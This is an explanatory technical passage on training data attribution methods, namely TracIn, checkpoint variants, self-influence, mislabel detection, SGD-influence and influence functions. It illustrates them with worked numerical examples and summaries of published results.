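The true loss is higher than predicted after both steps because the squared loss curves upwards, so a straight line that touches it at one point lies below it everywhere else. The loss of a deep network doesn't curve upwards everywhere, so the estimate can be too low or too high.

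The scores no longer sum exactly to the total change. The predictions are off by 5% for A and 8% for B, but by 28% for the two together, because the contributions partly cancel out and the errors don't. A smaller learning rate helps, since the error shrinks with the square of the step length. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate for A's step would be off by 0.5%.

Barez and colleagues list approximation errors that compound over a training run as an unsolved problem in tracing behaviour back to training data. Errors can add up in this formula, but an error in one term does not affect the others, because each term uses the real parameters from the run.

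Pruthi and colleagues checked the estimate on MNIST with a small network that had three hidden layers and 240,000 parameters. For 100 random test images, they compared the predicted and actual change in loss at every training step. The Pearson correlation between the two, which measures how closely their relationship follows a straight line, was 0.978.

This is good, though limited, evidence that the steps were short enough. The correlation would be just as high if every prediction were half the true change, and a few large changes early in training could account for much of it. The comparison also used the change caused by a whole minibatch, so it did not test how the method divides that change among the minibatch's examples.

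Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) measured this error in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, using GPT-2 small, a language model that is tiny by current standards. The estimate was generally within 10% of the actual change in loss at each step, and adding a term for the curvature of the loss brought the error below 4%.

### What makes an example a proponent or an opponent

In the linear model, the dot product of two gradients is the product of the two errors multiplied by the dot product of the two inputs. At the first step, A and the test example have errors of −1 and −1 and an input product of 1. At the second, B and the test example have errors of 1.1 and −0.9 and an input product of 1.5. By this measure, B's input is more similar to the test input than A's is, which makes B's step more harmful to the test example. The step lowers the model's prediction for B and also for similar inputs.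 If B's target had been 1, its step would have helped the test example more than A's did.

A strong opponent is therefore often an example that resembles the test example but pulls the prediction the other way. Liu and Pruthi (2021), in *TracIn*, a post on Google's research blog, give a case from a model that interprets requests to a voice assistant. The top opponent of "disable my alarm" was "disable my timer", and both were spoken while an alarm was active. They concluded that people often mix up the two words. On ImageNet, the opponents of a chameleon photograph included an agama, a related lizard, but also broccoli and jackfruit. Pruthi and colleagues present their examples as illustrations, not as an evaluation, so these cases don't show how often the list of opponents makes sense.

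A proponent need not have the same label as the test example. Liu and Pruthi describe a photograph of a zucchini held by a seat belt, which the model tends to classify as a seat belt. Training images of seat belts raise the loss on this photograph. Training images of zucchinis lower it, and so does an image labelled "sunglasses" that also contains a seat belt.

An example with invented probabilities shows how this can happen. In a softmax classifier, each example has one error per class, so the dot product of two examples' errors replaces the product of two single errors. Suppose the model gives the test photograph probabilities of 0.2 for zucchini, 0.7 for seat belt and 0.1 for sunglasses. Its errors are (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). For the sunglasses image, the probabilities in the same order are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the errors are (0.1, 0.7, −0.8). The dot product is positive (0.33) because training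 on either image lowers the seat-belt logit. If the last layer also receives similar features for the two images, training on the sunglasses image lowers the loss on the zucchini photograph.

Proponents lower the loss on whatever label the test example has, even a wrong one. If a test photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", its proponents are the training examples that make the model more likely to call it a dog. This is partly why Pruthi and colleagues chose neutral terms instead of "helpful" and "harmful", which earlier work had used. If the test example has no label, Liu and Pruthi suggest using the gradient of the model's prediction score instead of the gradient of the loss.

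### Dividing the credit within a minibatch

Real training runs update the parameters using many examples at once, and the idealised score has no rule for dividing the loss change among them. Suppose A and B form one minibatch. The step averages their starting gradients, (−1, 0) and (1, 1), and moves the weights to (0, −0.05). The test loss rises from 0.500 to 0.525. Splitting this change equally gives both examples a score of −0.013 and makes A an opponent, although its own gradient would have lowered the test loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd reject the equal split because it does not separate the examples that helped from those that hurt.

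The gradient estimate provides a natural division. A minibatch gradient is an average of per-example gradients, so its dot product with the test gradient is an average of separate dot products. Pruthi and colleagues give each of the $b$ examples in the minibatch its own term:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\;z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')$$

A now gets 0.050 and B gets −0.075. The sum is −0.025, which matches the actual change to three decimal places.

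Wang and colleagues further justify this division with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result. It gives each participant the average of what they add across every order in which the participants could join. In our minibatch, A's half of the step lowers the test loss by 0.0488 on its own and by 0.0525 if B's half is already in place, so A's Shapley value is 0.0506. B's is −0.0759. Wang and colleagues prove that these values would equal the TracIn terms if the loss were exactly linear along the step. A's contribution would then be the same whether or not B had joined.

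When the curvature of the loss matters, the contributions of different examples interact. The curvature term from Wang and colleagues reduces the credit given to an example that shares its minibatch with similar ones. They present this as a way to divide credit among copies in the training set, but the term includes only examples from the same minibatch, so it does little to divide credit among copies that appear in different steps.

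The Shapley interpretation also does not make TracIn a prediction of what training on less data would do. It is based on the effect each subset of the minibatch would have had at a given step, but every step starts from the parameters reached by training on all the data.

### From every step to a few checkpoints

The score still requires the parameters and the minibatch from every step. TracInCP, the practical version, uses only the $k$ checkpoints that the training software saved:

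$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,g_{t_i}(z)\cdot g_{t_i}(z')$$

where $t_i$ is the step at which the software saved checkpoint $i$.

Liu and Pruthi call the checkpoints a sketch of the training process. The derivation assumes that, between neighbouring checkpoints, training visits each example exactly once and keeps the learning rate constant. It also assumes that the gradients at a checkpoint are close to those when the example was visited, possibly many steps earlier. Pruthi and colleagues save checkpoints at the ends of epochs to satisfy the one-visit assumption. They consider the scores useful even when this assumption fails, but the scores may then not sum to anything near the total loss change. The formula also omits the factor $1/b$, which does not affect the ranking if all minibatches are the same size.

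In the worked example, a checkpoint saved after the steps on A and B has weights (−0.01, −0.11). From this checkpoint, TracInCP gives A a score of 0.108 and B a score of −0.141, compared with actual contributions of 0.095 and −0.162. The signs and the order are right, but the two scores sum to −0.033, about half of the true total.

One advantage of TracInCP is that it largely ignores the order in which examples came up in training. If training had used B first, A's step would have lowered the test loss by 0.120 instead of 0.095, because the model would have had more error to correct. Pruthi and colleagues therefore see the checkpoint version as, in a sense, an improvement on the idealised score. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that it comes closer to the average over many runs, since identical examples no longer get different scores. The order still has some effect because it changes the checkpoint's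 parameters.

### Which checkpoints to use

Pruthi and colleagues also tested how the choice of checkpoints affects TracInCP on MNIST. They computed TracInCP scores for 100 test images using different sets of checkpoints and correlated them with the scores from every step. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with the full scores better than the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, especially when the loss was falling fast at those points. Checkpoints chosen this way also did better than the same number of evenly spaced ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd report a stronger result, that a few well-chosen checkpoints beat a larger number of evenly spaced ones, but Pruthi and colleagues describe a comparison of equal numbers.

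These correlations measure how well the sum over checkpoints approximates the full sum over every training step. The full sum was the standard of comparison, so the correlations don't show whether it identifies the right examples.

Late checkpoints provide little information about influence because an example's gradient is almost zero once the model fits it well. A TracInCP term multiplies two gradients, so if the errors on the training and test examples both shrink by a factor of 10, the term shrinks by a factor of about 100. After 200 passes over A and B, both training errors are close to 0 and the final checkpoint gives both examples a score close to 0, even though steps on A had lowered the test loss by 3.25 and steps on B had raised it by the same amount. In a real network, the ranking at a late checkpoint depends heavily on which training examples the model still gets wrong. Pruthi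 and colleagues note that misclassified training examples have large gradients and appear as strong proponents or opponents of many different test examples. They removed these examples from some of their lists to make the pattern clearer.

A learning rate that falls during training further reduces the weight of late checkpoints. For CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues used nine checkpoints, 30 epochs apart, and cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 over the run. By our calculation, the first three checkpoints have about 90% of the total weight. They got similar results at finding mislabeled examples when they weighted all nine checkpoints equally, so the exact weights may not matter much for that task.

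Pruthi and colleagues also advise against using checkpoints from the beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, but skipping them can leave out real contributions. Wang and colleagues tracked which kinds of text helped GPT-2 predict a mathematical passage during the first 10,000 steps. General web pages contributed positively at first, but their contribution soon turned negative and then approached zero. Scientific papers contributed far more than their share of the data would suggest. If general text teaches the model the basics of language, as Wang and colleagues suggest, an analysis that skips the early steps will miss that contribution.

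The ranking of images also depends on the stage of training. When Pruthi and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images at different checkpoints, the wrongly labelled images near the top included more deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more trucks at the 150th. They think this is because the network learns different classes at different times. Wang and colleagues warn that TracInCP may deviate significantly from the idealised score and depends heavily on which checkpoints are selected.

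Later researchers have made very different choices:

- *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) and *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) use only the final checkpoint.
- *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) treats the selection as a setting to choose and uses the last ten epochs.
- *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) uses three checkpoints at large drops in validation loss, which follows the original advice most closely.
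- *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses checkpoints at epochs 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 for a language task and averages the scores over 20 training runs.

All of these papers call the method TracIn or TracInCP, so a poor result for "TracIn" in a comparison may come from a version that uses only the final checkpoint. In that version, the learning rate multiplies every score equally, so the scores reflect only the similarity of two gradients in the finished model. Pruthi and colleagues had warned that this could give noisy results. In *MathaMAGICal*, a gradient product from a single checkpoint had almost no correlation with the results of retraining. A method that followed stretches of 100 training steps scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on the same measure, for a model with 152 million parameters. That method also accounts for how later steps change an example's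 effect, so the number of checkpoints alone doesn't explain the gap.

### Scores for examples the model never saw

TracInCP can score any example, whether or not it was used in the training run, because it needs only the example's gradient at each checkpoint. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also interpret the formula as an estimate of how much the example would have lowered the test loss if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint.

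Suppose a third example, C, has input (0, 1) and target 2, and we never train on it. At the checkpoint after the steps on A and B, the model predicts −0.11 for C, so C's gradient is (0, −2.11). Its TracInCP score is 0.112, slightly higher than A's 0.108, so C would rank as the top proponent of a prediction it had no effect on. The score does predict the effect of a single step quite accurately, since a step on C from this checkpoint would lower the test loss by 0.107.

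This makes the score useful for choosing new data, because a developer can rank candidate examples before training on them. But a high score is not evidence that a model trained on a document. An author trying to show that a company used a particular book would need separate evidence, such as the training records. Pruthi and colleagues note that an example from outside the training set had no effect on the training process or its checkpoints.

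The score also doesn't show what would have happened if C had been in the training set from the start. Each training step on C would have changed the later parameters, and therefore the gradients of A, B, C and the test example. TracInCP takes all its gradients from a run without C, so each term estimates the effect of a single step on C at one checkpoint. The sum leaves out how earlier steps on C would have changed the effect of later ones.

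The same problem affects forecasts for examples that were in the run. *Simfluence* (2023) treats influence methods as simulators that predict the loss in a new training run from the list of examples it will use. It shows that the idealised TracIn score corresponds to a simulator in which an example changes the test loss by the same amount each time it is used, whatever the model has already learned. In the worked example, one step on A lowered the test loss by 0.095. This simulator would therefore predict that ten steps on A alone lower the loss by 0.95, from 0.5 to −0.45, but a squared error cannot be negative. The actual loss after ten steps is 0.061, because each step leaves less error for the next one to correct.

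## Self-influence: tracing an example to itself

TracInCP multiplies the gradients of two examples, and nothing in the formula requires the examples to be different. If the test example is the training example itself, each dot product becomes the squared length of one gradient:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,g_{t_i}(z)\cdot g_{t_i}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\lVert g_{t_i}(z)\rVert^2$$

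This sum, the example's *self-influence*, estimates how much training on the example lowered its own loss. In the linear model trained on A and B, A's gradient at the checkpoint after the two steps is (−1.01, 0) and B's is (0.88, 0.88). With a learning rate of 0.1, A's self-influence is 0.102 and B's is 0.155. The score is never negative, so every example is a proponent of itself under TracInCP.

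Self-influence is therefore a difficulty score, closely related to GraNd. GraNd averages the gradient's length over several runs at one point in training, while self-influence adds up the squared length at several points in one run. Influence on a different example also depends on the angle $\theta$ between the two gradients:

$$g(z)\cdot g(z')=\lVert g(z)\rVert\,\lVert g(z')\rVert\cos\theta$$

The cosine between an example's gradient and itself is 1, so the gradient's direction has no effect on self-influence.

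### Hard examples and influential ones

Two examples can have equal self-influence but very different effects on the rest of the data. Suppose the linear model starts with both weights at 0 and trains on 100 examples. Of these, 98 are ordinary, with input (1, 0) and target 1. One is rare, with input (0, 1) and target 1. The last has the ordinary input (1, 0) but the wrong target, −1. The model initially predicts 0 for every input, so every example's gradient has length 1.

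The table shows each kind of example's self-influence at the start, its influence on an ordinary test example, and its self-influence at a checkpoint 100 steps later. Each step uses the average gradient of all 100 examples and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Training example | Self-influence, start | Influence on ordinary test example, start | Self-influence, after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00004 |
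| Rare | 0.1 | 0 | 0.082 |
| Mislabelled | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.392 |

At the start of training, self-influence does not distinguish the three examples, although one helps the test example, one has no effect on it and one harms it. After 100 steps, the ordinary examples' gradients have almost vanished because each step on one of them also reduced the error on the others. Steps on other examples did not reduce the rare example's error in this way, so its gradient shrank less. Later in training, self-influence is therefore higher for examples that the model cannot learn from the rest of the data, but it still doesn't show whether those examples affect the model's predictions on others.

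The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes the same split in real networks. Examples that a network has to memorise often influence test examples of the same unusual kind. Some do not, either because their labels are noisy or because they are so rare that the test set contains nothing like them.

### Self-influence and memorisation

Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang measured memorisation by leaving examples out of training. An example's score is the fall in the chance of getting it right:

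$$\text{mem}(z)=\Pr[\text{correct on } z\mid\text{trained with } z]-\Pr[\text{correct on } z\mid\text{trained without } z]$$

The probabilities are taken over the random differences between training runs. If networks get a photograph right 99% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.79. Retraining separately for every example would take too long, so Feldman and Zhang left out 30% of the data at a time and averaged over many runs. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) write in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* that this can still require training thousands of models.

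*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes the memorisation score as an example's influence on itself, which makes it the leave-one-out counterpart of TracIn's self-influence. The score is the probability that a network predicts the example's label correctly when trained on it, minus the same probability when the example is left out. If networks fit nearly all their training data, the first probability is close to 1, so the score is roughly how often networks that never saw the example get it wrong. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the score therefore measures generalisation from the other examples more than memorisation.

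The two scores should agree on an example that the network eventually fits without support from the other data, as long as some checkpoints were saved before the network fit it. The rare example in the table is one such case. Its gradient stays large for many steps, and a model trained without the example would keep predicting 0 for that input.

Self-influence and memorisation should disagree if the network never fits the example. The model in the table converges to a prediction of about 0.98 for the mislabelled example, whose target is −1. This example has the highest self-influence of all, but leaving it out of training would only change the prediction from 0.98 to 1, so the model has memorised almost nothing about it.

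They can also disagree if the network fits an example before the first checkpoint. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023) gave 20% of training images wrong labels and compared TracIn with a score that needs no trained network. TracIn was better than that score at finding the wrong labels on CIFAR-100 but worse on Fashion-MNIST, a simpler set of clothing pictures. The first TracIn checkpoint came from epoch 20, and the paper suggests that the network had already memorised some of the wrong Fashion-MNIST labels by then.

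There is little direct evidence of agreement. *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) compared TracIn self-influence with the memorisation of features unique to one training image. On MNIST the correlation was 0.43 across the 15 images with the highest self-influence and the 15 with the lowest. Selecting extremes in this way tends to exaggerate a correlation. There was no strong correlation on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, where the network also memorised unique features in many images with low self-influence.

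Scores related to self-influence agree better with Feldman and Zhang's estimates. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) recorded the training iteration after which a network always classified each CIFAR-100 image correctly, and found a rank correlation of 0.83 with the estimates. *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) summed each example's loss over training and found a "very high cosine similarity" with the estimates. Cosine similarity is hard to interpret here because all the scores are positive. Two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, though less if most scores are near zero.

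Ravikumar and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about how training converges, that a group's average summed loss sets an upper limit on its average memorisation. A group with a low summed loss therefore cannot be heavily memorised, but a high summed loss does not guarantee memorisation. The mislabelled example in the table, for instance, has a persistently high loss and almost no memorisation. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* similarly uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, summed over training. These results make a link between self-influence and memorisation plausible, since an example that the network learns late usually has a large parameter gradient until then.

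### Finding wrong labels

Pruthi and colleagues used self-influence to compare TracIn with two earlier methods. *Influence functions* use an example's gradient and the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to estimate the effect of removing that example. *Representer points* refit the last layer, then express a prediction as a weighted sum over the training examples. Pruthi and colleagues expected mislabelled examples to be strong proponents of themselves, because such examples are outliers and training on one lowers its loss on the wrong label.

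A ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 93.4% test accuracy. Then 10% of the training labels were changed to the incorrect class that this network scored highest. A new network trained on the altered labels reached 87.0% test accuracy and fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including most of the wrong ones. All three methods used only the last layer.

The training set had 50,000 images, 5,000 of them with wrong labels. An inspector who checked the first fifth of the TracInCP ranking would find over 80% of the errors, compared with under 50% for the other two methods and 20% for a random order. A perfect ranking would place all the errors in the first tenth. Correcting the labels found by TracInCP also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other methods.

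TracInCP probably benefited from its earlier checkpoints, because the other methods use only the end of training, when the network had already fitted most of the wrong labels.

TracIn also did best on MNIST, but there the network had probably memorised few of the wrong labels that self-influence found. Its accuracy on the training set, where 10% of the labels were wrong, was 89.94%, about what it would get by learning the true classes and none of the wrong labels. Listing the images whose labels disagree with such a network's predictions should therefore find most of the mislabelled images.

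### Why this is weak evidence about tracing

The test checks only an example's influence on itself. With 50,000 training images there are 2.5 billion pairs, and the ranking uses only the 50,000 that pair an image with itself. A method that gave the right self-influence scores but random numbers for every other pair would do just as well on this test, but it would be useless for tracing a misread scan to the training scans responsible. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the test is "just an evaluation approach" and that other ways of finding wrong labels may not involve influence.

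Because they used only the last layer, we can see exactly what their score contains. The gradient there is the error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by the features $h$, the numbers that the layer receives. Leaving aside the layer's constant terms, its squared length is

$$\lVert g(z)\rVert^2=\lVert p-y\rVert^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2$$

The first factor is the square of the error norm that EL2N averages over runs. A wrong label usually raises this factor, so the score can reveal a mislabeled example without comparing it with others.

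As with GraNd, a correctly labelled image with a large enough second factor can still score higher than a mislabelled one. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) similarly criticises self-influence for using only the gradient's length. A mislabelled example's gradient may be shorter than the clean examples' gradients even when it points in the opposite direction.

Direct measurement supports the premise that mislabeled examples have high self-influence. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) flipped 20% of the labels in several two-class datasets, then trained finished models further with and without individual examples. In one case, the measured self-influence separated flipped from unflipped examples almost perfectly. This supports using self-influence to find label errors, but it doesn't support the scores for pairs of different examples.

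Researchers still use the mislabelling test to judge attribution methods. *f-INE* (2025) randomly mislabelled 20% of MNIST, and its method beat TracIn by 0.05%, influence functions by 3.83% and TRAK, another gradient-based attribution method, by 13.85%. TracIn's lead over influence functions was thus far smaller than in the CIFAR-10 test, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the setting. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* divides each self-influence score by the sum of the scores of the top-ranked training examples. It uses ten examples for a ResNet-18 and a hundred for a vision transformer because those numbers worked best on this task, which makes a good result on the task less informative.

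### Comparisons with loss, margin and direction

If a wrong label stands out because its loss is high, a score based on loss might also find it. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* compared TracIn with loss, AUM's margins, VoG and other scores on 19 text and tabular datasets. Relabelling the 10% of examples that a detector scored as least trustworthy usually improved the final model more than relabelling random ones, but no detector was a "clear winner". The experiments used linear models and decision trees, so the results may not hold for deep networks. In the H-CAT benchmark, confidence and margin scores generally did better than gradient scores for image networks.

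AGRA was the most consistent detector. It compares the direction of an example's gradient with the average gradient of a minibatch that does not contain it. In the 100-example dataset above, the cosine with the average gradient at the start of training is close to 1 for an ordinary example, 0 for the rare one and −1 for the mislabelled one. AGRA can distinguish these three examples even though they have the same self-influence, but the rare one's low cosine would still make it look somewhat suspicious.

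The benchmark also undermines the usual way of creating test errors. Its labels came from imperfect automatic rules, whose mistakes follow patterns in the data. Detectors' results on these errors showed no clear correlation with their results when 30% of labels were randomised. Pruthi and colleagues created errors that were more plausible than random ones but still artificial.

Ravikumar and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection of wrong labels using the summed loss, which training computes anyway. An engineer who only wants to find wrong labels therefore has little reason to compute per-example gradients.

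Rare examples can look like label errors under any of these scores. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) computed self-influence with TRAK on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear on water. Waterbirds on land scored higher than waterbirds on water, although their labels were correct. In the benchmark, detectors mostly removed a larger share of the minority class than of the majority class. Deleting examples with high self-influence could therefore make a model worse on the groups it already handles badly.

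### Self-influence on noisy text

*Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) found higher average self-influence scores for jumbled text than for clean text in English, Hindi and Bengali. Text from a mismatched domain also scored higher.

Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, tested whether self-influence scores stay similar when they trained the same model twice with different batch sizes, data orders and starting parameters. The rank correlation between the two runs' TracIn scores was 0.94 to 0.95 for a model answering Google search queries from the Natural Questions dataset, and 0.87 to 0.90 for a translation model trained on Paracrawl, a very noisy collection of 100 million German-English sentence pairs. The ranges cover scores from the models' first and last layers.

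Agreement was lower within the top tenth of examples. The two top-tenth lists shared 80% to 87% of their examples on Natural Questions and 63% to 65% on Paracrawl. This is still much better agreement than for influence between different examples, where *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* had found rank correlations below 0.07 with influence functions. The models and tasks differed, but one likely reason is that self-influence depends only on the gradient's length, while influence on another example also depends on the angle between the two gradients.

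The scores were less stable when the model changed. Bejan and colleagues tested this with a version of self-influence that uses the Hessian. Scores from models with 220 million and 770 million parameters had correlations of 0.43 to 0.63, and scores from models with different attention mechanisms had correlations of 0.29 to 0.59.

Stable scores did not help find human labelling errors. Experts had checked 205 Natural Questions examples, and none of the mislabelled ones were in the top fifth of the Hessian-based ranking. When Bejan and colleagues shuffled the answers of 10% of the dataset, the top fifth contained 29% of these artificial errors and the top 30% contained 94%. Checking only the top fifth, as in the CIFAR-10 example, would have found only slightly more of them than checking a random fifth. Human errors may have ranked low because annotators repeat similar mistakes, so training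 on one wrong example lowers the loss on the others and their gradients are small.

Removing the highest-scoring examples did not always help. On Paracrawl, deleting the top 90% by TracIn raised the translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations on a 100-point scale, from 21.4 to 27.9. Deleting by the Hessian-based score raised it to 30.5. On Natural Questions, deleting the top 10% by TracIn lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 64.0 to 62.8. But when a model trained on Natural Questions answered questions from another dataset, deleting the top 5% by the Hessian-based score raised F1 from 20.6 to 23.5. Bejan and colleagues suggest that when a test set has the same systematic errors as the training set, learning those errors raises a model's score.

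Bejan and colleagues did better by keeping all the data and letting an algorithm choose, during training, which of 25 bands of self-influence to draw from. This method reached 29.3 BLEU on Paracrawl and an F1 of 64.3 on Natural Questions with TracIn scores. Bands based on text length, rare words, question type or word overlap did not give the same gains on question answering. They did not include bands based on the loss in that comparison, so a simpler score might have worked just as well.

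## What TracIn leaves out: later training steps and the optimiser

TracIn measures a training example's influence as the immediate change in test loss when the model trains on it. It does not account for later training steps, which may undo or enlarge that change.

The linear model from the TracIn example shows how much this can matter. Over ten steps on example A alone, the first step lowers the test loss by 0.095 and the tenth by 0.014. But skipping the first step raises the final loss by only 0.014, the same as skipping the tenth. Without the first step, the model would have made larger errors at every later step, so those steps would have lowered the loss by more and made up for most of the missing 0.095.

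*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines an example's *trajectory-specific leave-one-out* (TSLOO) influence as the change in final test loss when the example is left out of one training step. The starting parameters, learning rates and minibatches are otherwise unchanged. A positive value means that the loss is higher without the example, so the example helped. Measuring TSLOO requires repeating the rest of training for each example, so researchers usually estimate it.

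### Following a change to the end of training

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, derived an estimate that needs no second run. Suppose step $s$ uses example $z$ in a minibatch of $b$ examples. Leaving $z$ out shifts the parameters after that step by

$$\delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{b}\,g_s(z)$$

From then on, both runs use the same minibatches, but they compute slightly different gradients because their parameters differ. The Hessian $H_t$ of the minibatch loss describes how fast its gradient changes as the parameters move, so the two gradients differ by about $H_t\delta_t$. One step of SGD therefore turns the shift into

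$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \delta_t - \eta_t H_t\delta_t = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each later step multiplies the shift by another such factor. The dot product of the final shift with the final test gradient estimates the change in test loss:

$$\text{SGD-influence}(z,z') = \frac{\eta_s}{b}\,g_T(z')\cdot(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,g_s(z)$$

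If training used the example several times, Hara and colleagues add up the estimates for each use. They called the shift in the parameters SGD-influence, but later papers also use the term for this estimate of the change in loss.

Two replacements turn the formula into TracIn. The first replaces every factor $I-\eta_t H_t$ with $I$, as if later steps did not change the shift. The second replaces the test gradient at the end of training with the test gradient at step $s$. For the first of the ten steps on A, the full formula gives 0.0135, close to the true effect of 0.0143. The first replacement alone raises the estimate to 0.035, and both together raise it to 0.100, the TracIn estimate.

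In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe Hydra, a method that makes only the first replacement, by setting the Hessian to zero. They found that an accurate Hessian was important for good results.

### How long the effect of a step lasts

With a single parameter, the Hessian is one number, the curvature of the loss. If the curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each later step multiplies the shift by 0.9. The table shows how much of the shift remains for this curvature and two others.

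| Curvature | Left after 20 steps | Left after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 95% |
| −0.1 | 122% | 164% |

In a real network, the loss curves steeply upwards in some directions and is flat in others, so one part of an example's effect can vanish within a few dozen steps while another lasts to the end of training. TracIn's first replacement is harmless in the flat directions but overstates the effect in the steep ones. It understates the effect where the loss curves downwards, because the two runs drift further apart there.

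Hara and colleagues compute the estimate by working backwards through training. They start with the gradient of the test loss at the end of training, multiplying it by the factor for each step and taking its dot product with the gradients of the examples used in that step. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one test loss. The calculation doesn't require storing the Hessian, which is far too large, because it needs only the Hessian's product with a vector, and software can compute that directly as the gradient of a dot product. However, it does require the parameters from every step. Bae and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied the exact method to a network with more than 300,000 parameters.

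To test the estimate, Hara and colleagues trained models on only 200 examples, so that retraining without each one was practical. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, to compare the estimated ranking of the examples with the ranking from retraining. For logistic regression on census records, newsgroup posts and handwritten digits, SGD-influence scored 0.93 to 0.95. For a network with two layers of eight units, it scored 0.75 on the census records and 0.45 on the other two datasets. A tau of 0.45 means that about 72% of pairs are in the right order, so the estimate is useful but far from precise even for a tiny network.

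They also removed the most harmful training images according to SGD-influence and retrained larger networks on the rest. Removing 10 to 1,000 images from MNIST, or 10 to 100 from CIFAR-10, lowered the error rate significantly. A version that needs less computation, because it retraces only the last of 20 epochs, did about as well. But in the main experiment, the retrained networks were trained on all the images for the first 19 epochs and without the harmful ones only in the last, so this experiment can't show whether the shortcut misses effects from earlier epochs.

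### From fading effects to influence functions

If training uses an example many times, its total effect combines recent contributions with the remains of older ones. Suppose the model has settled near a minimum, so the gradients and the curvature hardly change from step to step. With one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weights on the contributions add up to

$$0.1\,(1+0.9+0.81+\dots)=\frac{0.1}{1-0.9}=1$$

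For any other positive curvature $h$, and a small enough learning rate, the sum is $1/h$. The same holds for many parameters:

$$\eta\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I-\eta H)^k = H^{-1}$$

In a dataset of $N$ examples, each accounts for $1/N$ of the average gradient, so the total effect of removing $z$ is approximately

$$\text{IF}(z,z')=\frac{1}{N}\,g(z')\cdot H^{-1}g(z)$$

This is the influence function that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017. The usual derivation starts from a minimum of the training loss and doesn't involve training steps. At that minimum, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. After one example is removed, the remaining gradients no longer do, and the inverse Hessian describes how far the minimum has to move for them to sum to zero again.

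The formula needs only the finished model, so it is much more convenient than retracing a whole training run. But it assumes that a single best set of parameters exists and that training has found it. Bae and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic for neural networks and the formula's link to actual retraining "tenuous". As Hara and colleagues point out, developers often stop training when validation error is lowest, so they are not seeking the minimum of the training loss. Wang and colleagues add that large language models are often trained on each document only once.

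Stopping early makes the influence function least accurate in flat directions. After 50 steps with a curvature of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the sum is 4.9, but the influence function uses its limit of 100, so it overestimates the effect about twentyfold. With a curvature of 1, the sum is 0.995 after the same number of steps, and the influence function is nearly exact.

Researchers often add a constant, called *damping*, to the curvature. Hara and colleagues added 1 to the diagonal of the Hessian because their networks had directions of negative curvature, where the plain formula is invalid. Even with damping, influence functions had a tau of 0.27 to 0.54 on the small networks, below SGD-influence on every dataset. They also did worse than SGD-influence for logistic regression, with a tau of 0.70 to 0.85, even though logistic regression has a single minimum.

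Bae and colleagues found a principled value for the damping constant, which is 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of steps. For 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the constant is 0.2, which gives 4.8 in the flat direction and 0.83 in the steep one. Both are reasonably close to the true sums, so damping partly corrects for training that stopped early.

Influence functions also give identical examples the same score regardless of when the model saw them, which Wang and colleagues count as a flaw. As with TracInCP, ignoring training order is suitable for predicting an average over many shuffled runs, but it is misleading for a model trained first on general web text and then on medical notes, because that order was deliberate.

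### DVEmb: scores ready for any test example

Hara and colleagues' method has to retrace training for every new test example. Wang and colleagues avoid this by calculating the part of the formula that doesn't depend on the test example and storing the result, which they call a *data value embedding* (DVEmb). Its dot product with the final gradient of any test example gives the influence score.

To make this affordable, they estimate the Hessian from the gradients of the examples in each minibatch. Multiplying this estimate by a vector requires only dot products between gradients, so the embedding of $z$ becomes

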